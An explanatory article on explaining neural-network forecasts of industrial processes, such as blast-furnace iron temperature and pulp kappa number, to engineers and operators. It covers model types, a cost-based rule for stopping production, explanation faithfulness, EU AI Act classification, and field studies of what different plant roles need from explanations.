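# Explaining industrial time-series forecasts to process engineers

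## How a plant forecasts from sensor data

Industrial time-series forecasting uses a plant's past sensor readings to predict how a temperature, a concentration or the condition of a machine will change. Staff in steelworks, pulp mills, chemical plants and mines use these forecasts to decide whether to adjust, slow or stop production. Many newer forecasting models are deep neural networks, which output a number without a reason for it. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) try to provide those reasons.

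### The plant and its data

*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper et al., 2021) defines the process industry as industry that turns materials, rather than parts, into products by following a recipe or formula. It includes oil and gas, chemicals, pulp and paper, metals, cement and food. Production often runs around the clock, and one unit feeds the next, so a disturbance travels downstream. Operators watch the process from a control room and act on it from minute to minute. Process engineers are responsible for how it runs and for improving it, usually over hours to months.

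Instruments on the equipment measure temperature, pressure, flow, level, vibration and chemical composition. According to Ben Yosef (2025), in *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting*, supervisory control software usually collects each reading from the instrument, and a database called a data historian stores it with a time stamp. He estimates that a modern plant has tens of thousands of sensors. Only some of these are relevant to any one forecast. Kotriwala and colleagues mention several hundred signals available for monitoring.

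Some of the most important quantities have no continuous sensor. Staff take a sample and a laboratory analyses it, so the result describes the process as it was some time ago. There is also process lag, the delay between a change in one variable and its effect on another, which can last hours and differs from variable to variable.

A plant also has operating modes, such as different product grades or production rates, each with its own normal sensor values. A model learns only from the modes in its training data. According to *MTS-CycleGAN* (2020), a study of blast furnaces, a furnace's model is no longer valid when the furnace runs in a mode absent from its historical data, even if another furnace's model has already learned that mode.

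### Two processes: a blast furnace and a digester

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten iron, called hot metal. Ore, limestone and coke (a fuel made from coal) go in at the top, and hot air enters near the bottom. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which removes oxygen from the ore. The material loaded at the top typically takes six to eight hours to pass through.

*Predictive control of blast furnace temperature in steelmaking* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a furnace at the South Korean steelmaker POSCO, where about 580 sensors give a reading every minute. No sensor can survive in the hottest parts, so staff infer conditions there from wall temperatures, gases and the iron that comes out. They measure hot metal temperature once an hour, in the channel that carries the iron away from the furnace. The target in the study is 1,500 to 1,510 °C. If the furnace runs too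 cold, iron can solidify inside it, causing blockages and, in severe cases, explosions. Operators therefore run it hotter as a buffer, which uses more fuel. To counter sudden temperature swings, they prefer to adjust the rate at which they inject pulverized coal. The plant's experts estimate that a change in that rate takes two to three hours to affect the temperature of the iron. A forecast would let operators adjust the coal before the iron runs cold, rather than wait hours after a cold measurement for the correction to take effect.

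The other process is pulp making. A digester is a pressure vessel in which wood chips cook in a chemical liquor until most of the lignin, the substance that binds the fibres, has dissolved. The kappa number indicates how much lignin remains. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues studied a digester at the Swedish pulp producer Södra. The ideal kappa number there is about 30, and they took 27 to 32 as the acceptable zone. Pulp outside the zone changes how much chemical the bleaching stage needs. Here too, operators wait several hours before they can see the effect of a change, according to the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*.

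Hot metal temperature and the kappa number are both key process variables: quantities that staff want to forecast and to keep in range.

### What goes into a forecast and what comes out

A multivariate forecaster takes in a window of recent readings from several sensors. Let n be the number of sensors and w the number of past time steps in the window. The readings form a matrix X with n rows and w columns, whose last column is the present time t. The forecast is then

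y(t+h) = f(X)

where y is the key process variable, h is the forecast horizon (how far ahead the model predicts) and f is the trained model. Past values of y usually make up one of the rows of X. Many models give values for several horizons at once, and some give a range for each horizon as well as a single value. Ben Yosef's model, for instance, takes readings from 31 sensors in a gas plant and forecasts up to 12 minutes ahead, with a low and a high estimate around the middle one.

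In the POSCO study, Lee and colleagues averaged the readings over ten-minute steps and used 27 series, including the coal rate and the temperature. Their input X is 27 by 24, or 648 numbers covering four hours, and the output is five temperatures covering the next 50 minutes. They had chosen most of the 27 series beforehand by ranking the 580 sensors with a separate model built from decision trees. Any later explanation of a forecast can include only the series they kept.

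Window sizes vary widely. The table adds a second blast furnace from *Attention Mechanism for Multivariate Time Series Recurrent Model Interpretability* (Schockaert, Leperlier and Moawad, 2020) and four processes from *LLM-Guided Task-Semantic Field Factorization for Industrial Process Forecasting* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

| Process | Source | Series (n) | Window | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
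| Blast furnace, POSCO | Lee and colleagues | 27 | 4 hours | Temperature over the next 50 minutes |
| Blast furnace | Schockaert and colleagues | 48 | 500 minutes | Temperature 3 hours ahead |
| Preheating of a steel ladle | Zong and colleagues | 14 | 5 hours | Temperature over the next 25 minutes |
| Thickening of mine tailings | Zong and colleagues | 5 | 30 minutes | Concentration now |
| Penicillin fermentation (simulated) | Zong and colleagues | 23 | 24 hours | Concentration at the time of the laboratory test |
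| Tennessee Eastman chemical process (simulated) | Zong and colleagues | 33 | 1 hour | Product composition, known only after a delay |

The window should be at least as long as the longest relevant lag. Schockaert and colleagues chose 500 minutes because that is the longest reaction time among their inputs. The four-hour window at POSCO covers the coal's lag but not the time the ore takes to descend, so a poor charge from six hours ago can affect the forecast only if it shows up in the last four hours of sensor readings.

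Training adjusts the numerical weights inside f until its outputs come close to the historical data. Engineers then test f on data not used in training. Lee and colleagues' standard network had a root mean square error of 9.9 at 50 minutes, in units roughly equivalent to degrees Celsius, while the target band is only 10 degrees wide.

### The models

The POSCO network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it processes the columns of X one after another and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In simplified form, its memory c at step k is

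c(k) = a(k) · c(k−1) + b(k) · g(k)

The network computes the new content g(k) and the gates a(k) and b(k) from the current readings and the previous state. The gates lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. After the last column, a final layer converts the state into the forecast.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, published in 2021, combines an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each past time step. Another part of the model assigns a weight to each input series. Both sets of weights are available with every forecast, so researchers often describe the model as interpretable. The Södra forecasts and Ben Yosef's both use this model.

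A soft sensor differs from these in purpose. It is any model that uses easily measured quantities to estimate one that is hard to measure online, so h is zero in the notation above. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, consider soft sensing the area where industry has adopted machine learning the most. The kappa number is a natural candidate for soft sensing. DataHub's *Kamyr digester* is a public dataset for testing whether a model can predict it well enough, and the engineering company AFRY already markets a kappa prediction tool to mills.

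Plants and researchers use different models. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) reports that partial least squares, a linear statistical method that copes well with noisy and overlapping sensors, remains widespread in industry. In soft-sensor research, deep learning is now mainstream, according to *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025). Newer designs have not replaced the LSTM in this research. Zong and colleagues compared eight types of network. When the networks ran without the team's own add-on, the LSTM had the lowest average error on ladle preheating, less than half that of PatchTST, a transformer from 2023. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the LSTM tied for first with the GRU, a close relative, but no network without the add-on explained more than about 6% of the variation under operating conditions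 that were partly new to it.

The main novelty of the past two years is the time-series foundation model. Developers train it on many series, and users can then apply it to a new one without re-estimating its parameters. This is called zero-shot forecasting (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 187 industrial tasks from nine sources. Google's TimesFM-3 did best overall, with an error 29% lower than that of a simple rule that repeats earlier values. The margin was 65% on a metro train's air system but only 8% on offshore drilling, where another model did better. None of the nine sources is a blast furnace or a digester. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025), which predates TimesFM-3, found that foundation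 models did not consistently beat small dedicated models by enough to justify their size, even after further training on the target data.

Reports from working plants give less detail about the models. *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes a system at Nanjing Steel in China that uses data from more than a thousand blast-furnace sensors to predict the temperature trend up to two hours ahead with over 90% accuracy. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) repeats the accuracy figure, which cannot be compared with an error in degrees because it refers to the trend. For the chemical company Evonik's Marl and Antwerp sites, engineers instead simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models and trained fast AI models on the results. The AI models recommend how to run the plant, and the operator makes the final decision.

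### Forecasting, anomaly detection and fault diagnosis

Kotriwala and colleagues list several other uses of AI on the same sensor data, and two of them, anomaly detection and fault diagnosis, are easy to confuse with forecasting. An anomaly detector classifies the current readings as normal or unusual. Fault diagnosis looks for the cause of an existing problem, often by choosing from a list of known faults. A forecasting model predicts a future value on a continuous scale. Predictions of equipment failure fall in between, since they concern the future but may be a simple yes or no.

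The distinction matters because researchers often borrow explanation methods from the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew on a method that finds input changes that would have made a classifier choose another class. Because a kappa forecast of 34 is a number and not a class, they had to specify which outcome would count as different, and used the zone from 27 to 32.

### Why the weights do not explain the forecast

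The owner of a trained network can print every weight in it. An LSTM of the size used at POSCO has roughly 98,000 weights, according to the standard formula, but no one can learn anything about the furnace from a single weight.

In a linear model, the weights show how each sensor reading affects the forecast. Partial least squares, for example, produces a formula with one weight for each sensor at each time step. If the weight for the coal rate two hours ago is 0.5, a coal rate one unit higher at that time raises the forecast by 0.5 degrees, whatever the other sensors read.

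In the LSTM each sensor enters through 572 weights, and the network applies the same 572 at every time step, so none of them belongs to the coal rate of two hours ago. Each new state then mixes all 27 current readings with all 143 numbers in the previous state. The gates complicate matters further, because they multiply. Suppose a coal reading adds something to the memory at the first of the 24 steps. If the gate a stays at 0.99 for the remaining 23 steps, 79% of that addition is left at the end; if it stays at 0.9, 9% is left. The gate values depend on the other sensors, so the same coal reading can weigh heavily in one forecast and hardly at all in the next. (This is only the direct path through the memory. The reading also affects the later gates.)

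### Kinds of explanation

An explanation therefore takes further work, and it can come from the model itself or from a separate method. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own parts, such as the attention weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Other authors call this intrinsic or ante-hoc, and some, including the EXPLAIN Project, reserve the term for models simple enough to read whole, such as linear regressions and decision trees. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is not that simple, because although its attention weights are visible, further layers transform the data after the model applies them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the model after training, for instance by varying the inputs and recording how the forecast changes. It can work on a model with no readable parts, but it adds a second calculation that may itself be wrong.

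Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one forecast, such as tonight's fall in hot metal temperature, and a global one concerns the model's general behaviour. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that plant staff mostly need local explanations, though they present this as an untested thesis. Schockaert and colleagues built a global explanation by averaging local ones over their training period. Such an average can mislead in a plant with several operating modes, because a sensor that is decisive in a rare mode will rank low overall.

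## Why a forecast needs a reason before production is stopped

Whether staff need an explanation depends on what they will do with the forecast. The clearest case is a forecast of equipment failure, when they must either stop production or keep running. Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2019) write in *TSXplain* that nobody can shut down big industrial machines just because a network has predicted a high anomaly score. Staff need more than the score to decide, because stopping and continuing both have costs.

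### The cost of stopping and the cost of running on

Let S be the cost of a planned stop, F the cost of an unplanned failure and p the probability of failure if the plant runs on. Assume for now that stopping prevents the failure. Stopping then costs S for certain, while running on costs pF on average, so stopping is cheaper when

p > S/F

In this illustrative example, a planned stop costs €200,000 and an unplanned failure costs €1.5 million, so stopping costs less on average when the probability of failure is above 0.133. The model forecasts a probability of 0.30. Continuing to run would cost €450,000 on average, so the engineer should stop.

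Suppose she also sees an explanation, according to which the forecast rests almost entirely on one vibration sensor. Technicians have had trouble with this sensor, and she judges it 70% likely to be faulty. If the reading is false, the risk of failure is only 0.01. If it is true, the risk is 0.30, as forecast. Her own estimate becomes

p = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.097

This is below the threshold. Continuing production now costs €145,500 on average, less than stopping it, so the decision reverses, as it does at any fault probability above about 57%. The 70% comes from what the engineer knows about the instrument, not from the explanation. She needed the explanation only to learn that this knowledge mattered.

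She may not have to rely on the 70% estimate. If a technician can test the sensor in time, she can stop production if the reading is true and keep running if it is false. The average cost is then 0.3 × €200,000 + 0.7 × €15,000, or €70,500, so a reliable test is worth up to €75,000. A test can save money even when the explanation doesn't change the decision. If she had put the chance of a sensor fault at 20%, p would be 0.242 and she would still stop, but testing first would save €37,000 on average.

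An explanation therefore has decision value only if it can change the engineer's action or direct a check. If she finds that the forecast rests on six sensors she has no reason to doubt, she may feel reassured, but she would have stopped production anyway. Kotriwala and colleagues similarly say that an explanation should help people judge whether the output is correct and choose the right response, often under time pressure. They also cite research in which explanations had no effect on decisions.

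A wrong explanation can do harm. If it attributes the forecast to a faulty sensor when the forecast actually relies on healthy ones, the risk is still 0.30, and an engineer who keeps production running loses €250,000 more on average than one who stops it. The argument for showing explanations therefore depends on their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model computed.

If a stop prevents the failure only with probability e, the rule's threshold rises to S/(eF), which is 0.167 in the example when e is 0.8. Staff can also slow or adjust production instead of stopping it, and each option has its own cost. Many models forecast a temperature or a kappa number rather than a probability of failure, so the engineer needs to estimate the chance that the true value will cross a limit. A prediction interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability)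 is a starting point for that estimate.

### Unnecessary stops and lost confidence

Where a failure costs far more than a stop, the threshold for stopping is low, and most stops near it are unnecessary. At the example's threshold, 13 out of 15 stops prevent no failure. The 15 stops cost €3 million, the same as the two failures they prevent, so the plant breaks even. But the operators have been through 13 unnecessary shutdowns and may well conclude that the model does not work. An explanation could help by showing that a warning was reasonable even though nothing was wrong.

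The costs also change from week to week. A planned stop means lost output, energy for the restart and often substandard product until the process settles. It can also idle everything downstream. The extra loss is small just before scheduled maintenance, so a forecast that justifies a stop then may not justify one a month earlier. A false alarm causes problems even when production continues. If operators at POSCO's blast furnace inject more coal after a false forecast of cold iron, the extra heat arrives hours later in a furnace that did not need it.

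Operators who lose confidence in a system can switch it off. Kotriwala and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, describe this as a known problem with model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the process to calculate its moves several steps ahead. They expect operators to switch off unexplained machine-learning models in a similar way, but present this as a thesis that still needs testing. Most of the Kotriwala team work for ABB, which sells automation to process plants.

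The comparison is also weaker than it looks because industrial model predictive control commonly uses linear models that a specialist can read, and operators switched it off anyway. A readable model is evidently not enough if operators cannot see why the controller is acting. The EXPLAIN Project concludes that trust also depends on whether workers keep control over the AI and find it useful over the long term.

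### How a confident forecast can be wrong

A trained network returns a number for any input of the right size, including readings from a broken sensor. The resulting forecast looks the same on screen as a sound one.

Forecast errors can come from the readings themselves. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, describe distortions that set off no alarm because the value still looks plausible. A flow meter drifts, a temperature reading lags behind the process, or a value goes stale because no new sample has arrived. Some readings are calculated from others and inherit their errors. An explanation that names the influential sensors narrows down what to check, but the engineer still needs an independent instrument to check against. Zong and colleagues point out that two variables may agree only because they share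 an instrument, because software derives one from the other, or because a control action affects both.

Data can also go wrong between the instrument and the model. After maintenance, for instance, two channels may be swapped or a transmitter may report in different units. If a sensor that hardly mattered for years suddenly dominates the explanation, engineers have a reason to check the wiring before the process.

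A new operating mode is harder to spot. All the sensors may be healthy, and the explanation may list the ones an engineer would expect, even though the relationship the model learned between them no longer holds. In this case, comparing current readings with the training data is a better safeguard than explaining the forecast. The problem is likely to arise during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when advice matters most. Kotriwala and colleagues cite the observation that plants are highly automated in stable production but that operators get very little support in these other periods. These periods are also short, so the training data contains few examples of them.

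The model may also have learned a habit of the operators instead of a property of the process. Suppose operators raise the coal rate whenever they notice the iron cooling. Because coal takes two to three hours to act, the historical data will show colder iron in the 50 minutes after coal is added. A network could learn to forecast colder iron from extra coal, the reverse of coal's physical effect, and its forecasts would be accurate while the habit lasted. If operators then raised the coal rate for some other reason, the network would forecast colder iron with no physical reason for it.

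Ordinary testing would miss this fault because the test data come from the same operators. Kotriwala and colleagues mention such models, which do well in training and testing because of an unknown bias in the data, then fail in use. An engineer who sees that extra coal lowers the forecast has immediate reason to suspect the model. Of the faults described here, this one is the best argument for an explanation over a record of accuracy.

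### Advisory forecasts and automatic trips

The cost rule does not apply to emergencies. Plants with serious hazards have automatic safety trips that shut equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. For example, a trip closes a fuel valve when the pressure is too high. Trips use their own instruments and logic, separate from the system that runs the process. A trip does not need a forecast or an operator's consent, and the reason for it is obvious because a measurement has passed its limit.

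A forecast is advice that comes earlier, while an orderly stop is still possible. Kotriwala and colleagues expect machine learning to remain advisory in most industrial uses, with a person responsible for the decision. If the trip works, the failure the engineer is trying to avoid is usually an abrupt shutdown with damaged equipment, and F is its cost. Where people could be hurt, a comparison in euros is the wrong basis for a decision, and their protection should not depend on whether an operator believes a forecast.

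### What EU law requires

There may also be a legal reason to explain forecasts. The EXPLAIN Project describes many of the explainability requirements in the EU's AI Act as "directly relevant to industrial use cases involving safety". It cites Articles 13 and 14, which apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to make the system's operation transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. Neither article requires an explanation for each forecast, and a provider might argue that documented error rates and clear instructions are sufficient. An amending regulation, in force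 since 27 July 2026, did not change either article. Its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no amendments between Article 11 and Article 17.

A plant's AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that an outside body must assess. It can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Steel, pulp, chemicals and mining are not on the infrastructure list.

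In most cases the outcome depends on whether the system is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and components whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add that a system does not acquire a safety function merely by operating inside a regulated product.

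The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, and the Commission has published others for critical infrastructure. It drafted the guidelines in May, before the amendment took effect, but the amendment adopted the same interpretation of "safety function". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* helps to sort the examples for the electricity grid. The last two rows of the table apply the same criteria to the pulp digester and the blast furnace.

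| System | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Yes, if the equipment needs outside assessment | European Commission |
| AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | Yes, on the same condition | European Commission |
| Anomaly detection for monitoring grid shutdown procedures | Yes | McCann FitzGerald |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No | McCann FitzGerald |
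| Warning to a grid control room of an impending outage | No | European Commission |
| Kappa forecast for a pulp digester | No | Inference: it concerns quality |
| Forecast of hot metal temperature | Probably not | Inference: see below |

A system that only advises can still count as high-risk. The anomaly detector does and the outage warning does not, although a person may make the decision in both cases. The European Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. The same reasoning would exclude many plant forecasts, provided that trips and alarms work independently of them.

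It is unclear whether some forecasts are high-risk. A temperature forecast that is too high could lead operators to let a blast furnace run dangerously cold. But operators also have hourly measurements, and the forecast would be high-risk only if the furnace fell under one of the listed product laws. Forecasts of equipment failure are even harder to classify. In the guidelines, the European Commission treats detecting worn parts as a possible safety function if their failure could harm people or property, but not if the only loss would be financial. A forecast meant to prevent a compressor from being wrecked is therefore not clearly outside the high-risk class.

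The amendment also took machinery out of the full regime. It moved the EU's machinery law to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, and Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products in that section, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery law instead. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise this delay for leaving workers' protection uncertain. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. They may therefore include something like Articles 13 and 14.

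No plant has to comply with either article yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Providers do not yet know how much transparency will be enough. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that would give providers a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management.

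The EXPLAIN Project's claim therefore holds for AI with a protective role in pressure equipment, explosive atmospheres or public utilities, but not for most forecasts of quality or temperature. The case for explaining those forecasts has to rest on the decision itself.

### When a record of accuracy may be enough

Plant staff already trust instruments whose workings they could not describe, such as thermometers, because technicians calibrate them. They could treat a forecasting model the same way. If failures follow about 30% of the forecasts of 0.30 in every operating mode, and someone monitors that rate for changes, the engineer can put the forecast directly into the cost rule. A post-hoc explanation adds another possible source of error and more to read. Kotriwala and colleagues, who favour explanations, cite a study in which greater transparency made people worse at noticing a model's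 large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

This argument is strong where outcomes are known quickly. The hourly temperature measurements at POSCO allow up to 8,760 comparisons with the forecast in a year, so engineers can soon detect when a model starts to go wrong. For a forecast of this kind, continuous monitoring probably improves reliability more than explaining every value.

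Equipment failures are too rare to check a model's probabilities reliably against its track record. Suppose a model has given 20 warnings of 0.30 and six failures followed. The observed rate is 30%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, which includes the 13.3% threshold. To collect even this much evidence, the plant would have had to keep running through all 20 warnings, at an average cost of €450,000 each. When staff stop production instead, they never learn whether the failure would have happened. Testing on old data does not fully solve the problem, because earlier stops removed outcomes in the same way.

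An average record also gives little information about an unusual day, such as one with a faulty sensor. Automatic checks can cover part of this gap. In the method of Zong and colleagues, a language model first reads the process documents and describes each variable, including how the plant measures it. A small numerical model uses the descriptions to choose other sensors as independent evidence, and from these it estimates what each reading should be. During operation it compares the reading with the estimate and subtracts the typical disagreement among the other sensors, so that a real change in the process does not look like a fault. If the remaining disagreement is larger than 95% of those in clean data, the method corrects the reading before the forecast:

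corrected reading = (1 − v) · reading + v · estimate

The weight v lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the disagreement is rarer and when the estimate has proved reliable. The corrections reduced the average forecast error by 30.7% on real test data and by 80.3% where the researchers had corrupted the inputs themselves. With such a check, the faulty vibration sensor in the example might never have led to a forecast of 0.30, and the explanation would have been less useful. The method is not designed to catch a learned habit like the one with the coal rate, where every reading is correct.

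The other alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a linear one. An engineer who doubts a sensor can replace its reading with a normal value and work out the new forecast by hand, without a separate explanation method that might fail. The model may be less accurate, which would affect every forecast, while being able to read it helps only when a forecast is wrong for a reason someone can see. The weights can also mislead, since training may divide the weight among overlapping sensors in ways that have little to do with the process. A linear model trained on the same furnace data could also pick up the operators' coal habit, but an engineer could find the reversed sign among its weights before anyone relied on a forecast.

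## What engineers and operators need to see

In 2020 Schockaert and colleagues set out what an explanation of a blast-furnace forecast should contain. Schockaert worked for Paul Wurth, a Luxembourg company that builds blast furnaces. The team had three requirements:

- every prediction has its own explanation;
- the explanation gives the importance of each input variable;
- for each variable, it also gives the time in the recent past when the values mattered.

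The timing matters because process lags differ between variables and change with how the furnace is running. Suppose an explanation at POSCO gives a cut in the coal rate as the main reason the temperature will fall in the next 50 minutes. If operators made the cut two hours ago, the fall fits the known lag of two to three hours. If they made it ten minutes ago, the cut cannot cool the iron that soon, and an engineer should suspect that the model has learned something other than the effect of coal. The engineer could not distinguish these cases from an explanation that gave the coal rate without a time.

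The team derived these requirements from the behaviour of the furnace and from its view that process experts will not rely on a forecast without such insight. It reports no interviews with engineers or operators. The requirements do not cover how uncertain a forecast is or how staff could respond to it, and they set no limit on the length of an explanation. At POSCO, a full explanation would score all 648 input numbers for each of the five forecast temperatures. Adding up each sensor's scores over time would leave 27 numbers but remove the information about timing.

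### How operators look for a cause

Zhang and colleagues began by studying what operators already do. In autumn 2022 and spring 2023, they used contextual inquiry, interviewing and observing ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. Each one-hour session took place in the control room during a shift.

When the process became unstable, the operators had to judge whether the key process variable would stay within its limits and, if not, which adjustment would bring it back. They began by plotting related variables on a single graph covering up to the previous eight hours. If one had clearly deviated, it was the likely cause.

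If they could not settle the matter from the graph, they looked back weeks, months or even a year for a period when the same variables had behaved similarly, to see what staff had done then and what the result was. They did the same when nothing was wrong but they wanted to improve the process.

An operator who works like this can use a ranking of sensors to choose which variables to plot, but will then want to see the readings themselves on one time axis. If the operator searches back through eight hours of readings, an explanation of a model with a four-hour window, like the one at POSCO, cannot attribute the forecast to anything in the first four hours. A display can still show the older readings, but operators need to know that the forecast did not use them.

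A past case should continue beyond the matching sensor readings, so that the operator can see which action followed and how the pulp turned out. The model's input window ends at the present, so the software has to fetch the rest of the episode from the data historian.

Most of the operators had no previous knowledge of how machine-learning models work. The EXPLAIN Project points out that they also think in terms of cause and effect, whereas importance scores often reflect correlations. An operator could easily take "important for the forecast" to mean "responsible for the problem".

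The researchers watched people at work, so the study is good evidence of how operators search, although it does not report how many of the ten took each step. It is weaker evidence of what operators need, since they plot trends partly because their control systems offer trend plots. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that these systems have shaped operators' strategies. A prototype built around current practice, as the team's next one was, will feel familiar, but a different display might be quicker.

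### Confidence and guidance on action

The ten operators' habits show that, beyond the blast-furnace requirements, operators need to compare the current situation with past ones and to know what action to take. A list of influential sensors doesn't tell them what to do, because the most influential sensor may measure something nobody can change, such as the moisture of the incoming wood. Even when operators can change it, they need to know how much to change it and how long the effect will take.

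After three rounds of design work on forecasts for pulp making, mineral processing and power plants, the EXPLAIN Project concludes that forecasts should also show how uncertain they are. It argues that simulations cannot fully capture outside disturbances or the natural variability of a process, so operators cannot fully trust the adjustments calculated from them.

A kappa forecast of 31 lies inside Södra's acceptable zone of 27 to 32. If the prediction interval runs from 30 to 32, the operator can probably leave the digester alone. If it runs from 26 to 36, the pulp could be well outside the zone, and she may want an extra laboratory sample before deciding.

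Whether operators feel this need is less clear. In the 2024 evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, operators generally did not use a display of the model's past accuracy, though some had misread it.

### Differences between roles

Kotriwala and colleagues compare users by time pressure and expertise. Their comparison covers fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance, and is based on the team's experience in industrial projects rather than measurements. The table combines this comparison with findings from the studies discussed below the table.

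| Role | Time available | Expertise | What an explanation should offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Little: responds to short-term problems | Varies with experience at the plant | A few relevant sensors, on request |
| Process engineer | More: works on quality and efficiency over longer periods | Strong theory, deep knowledge of the process | Analysis of what went wrong, and of the model as a whole |
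| Maintenance engineer | More: plans work well ahead | Able to judge whether a failure forecast is correct | Support for a long-range forecast |
| Scheduler | Medium or short, depending on the production plan | Planning, with little machine learning | A justification of the outcome |
| Data scientist | Enough to examine several explanations | Models and statistics | Reasons for wrong predictions, in full technical detail |

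The entry for schedulers has the least supporting evidence. *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020) presents explanations designed for production planning experts, and describes them as wanting outcomes justified more than they want the model's workings explained. In *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer similarly distinguish between machine operators, field experts and AI experts, after a year of regular reviews with industrial partners. In their scheme, operators only have time to catch obvious mistakes, while field experts also look for smaller inaccuracies. This is a position paper, and they had not yet tested whether tailoring explanations to each role helps.

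*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports more detailed answers from the plastics maker REHAU. Researchers there were planning software that would use a model made of if-then rules to recommend settings for an extruder, a machine that melts plastic and forces it into shape. After a pilot interview with a director, they interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each: a current process engineer, a plant manager who had trained as one, and two members of the data department.

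The interviewees recommended giving operators two or three sentences of text on request. No more than four rules should apply at once, with three or four machine parameters mattering most. A process engineer would want to study the whole model, so it should have no more than 15 to 20 rules. These limits do not apply directly to a neural network, which has no rules to count, but 648 scores are far more than the three or four parameters recommended for operators.

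The head of the data department was willing to use an opaque model after rigorous statistical checks, but doubted that a post-hoc approximation would help other staff much unless it closely matched the original model.

The engineer and the plant manager also thought graphs were useless to operators, which contradicts the Swedish field study. Different jobs may explain some of the disagreement, since a REHAU operator typically runs one machine and a control-room operator watches a whole process. But REHAU's researchers interviewed former operators, not current ones, so the direct observations in Sweden deserve more weight for control rooms. *Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* also supports using graphs, since its 23 participants at a German energy company found charts helpful, while text tended to confuse them.

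Within each role, the need for explanation also varies with experience. The REHAU interviewees expected experienced staff to find many predictions obvious and to need no explanation for them. But when a model disagrees with experienced staff, convincing them may take a more detailed explanation.

### What process engineers ask for

Most of this field work concerns operators. Both Swedish studies recruited only control-room operators, and the EXPLAIN Project focused on them when designing its explanations. Data scientists also appear in the research more often than engineers. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) reports interviews with 36 people at Siemens, start-ups and other organisations, including 19 data scientists and one domain expert.

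Faubel et al. (2023), in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, include process engineers among the domain experts who should help develop and maintain a model. They expect direct users to ask why the system did not recommend what they would have preferred, and system engineers to ask how it works so that they can find and fix faults. A process engineer may well ask both questions.

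The best direct evidence comes from outside the process industry. Mević and Krivić interviewed four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about virtual metrology for *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, published in May 2026. Virtual metrology is a kind of soft sensor that estimates a property, such as a film's thickness, from the readings of the machine that deposits the film.

The two engineers who looked after daily production wanted to know what was wrong, where to look for the error and whether the inputs were within their limits. They also wanted the system to recognise maintenance, process changes and new products. The other two, who developed new processes, asked for a basic understanding of the algorithm, a measure of confidence and an indication of whether the model had enough data for the case at hand. They also wanted to see how changing certain parameters would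 affect the product.

The daily-production engineers seem to need much the same explanations as operators, so the task may be a better guide to the right explanation than the job title. REHAU's process engineer had both kinds of task, wanting to examine every decision that had gone wrong and to learn from the model about connections in the process that nobody had yet quantified.

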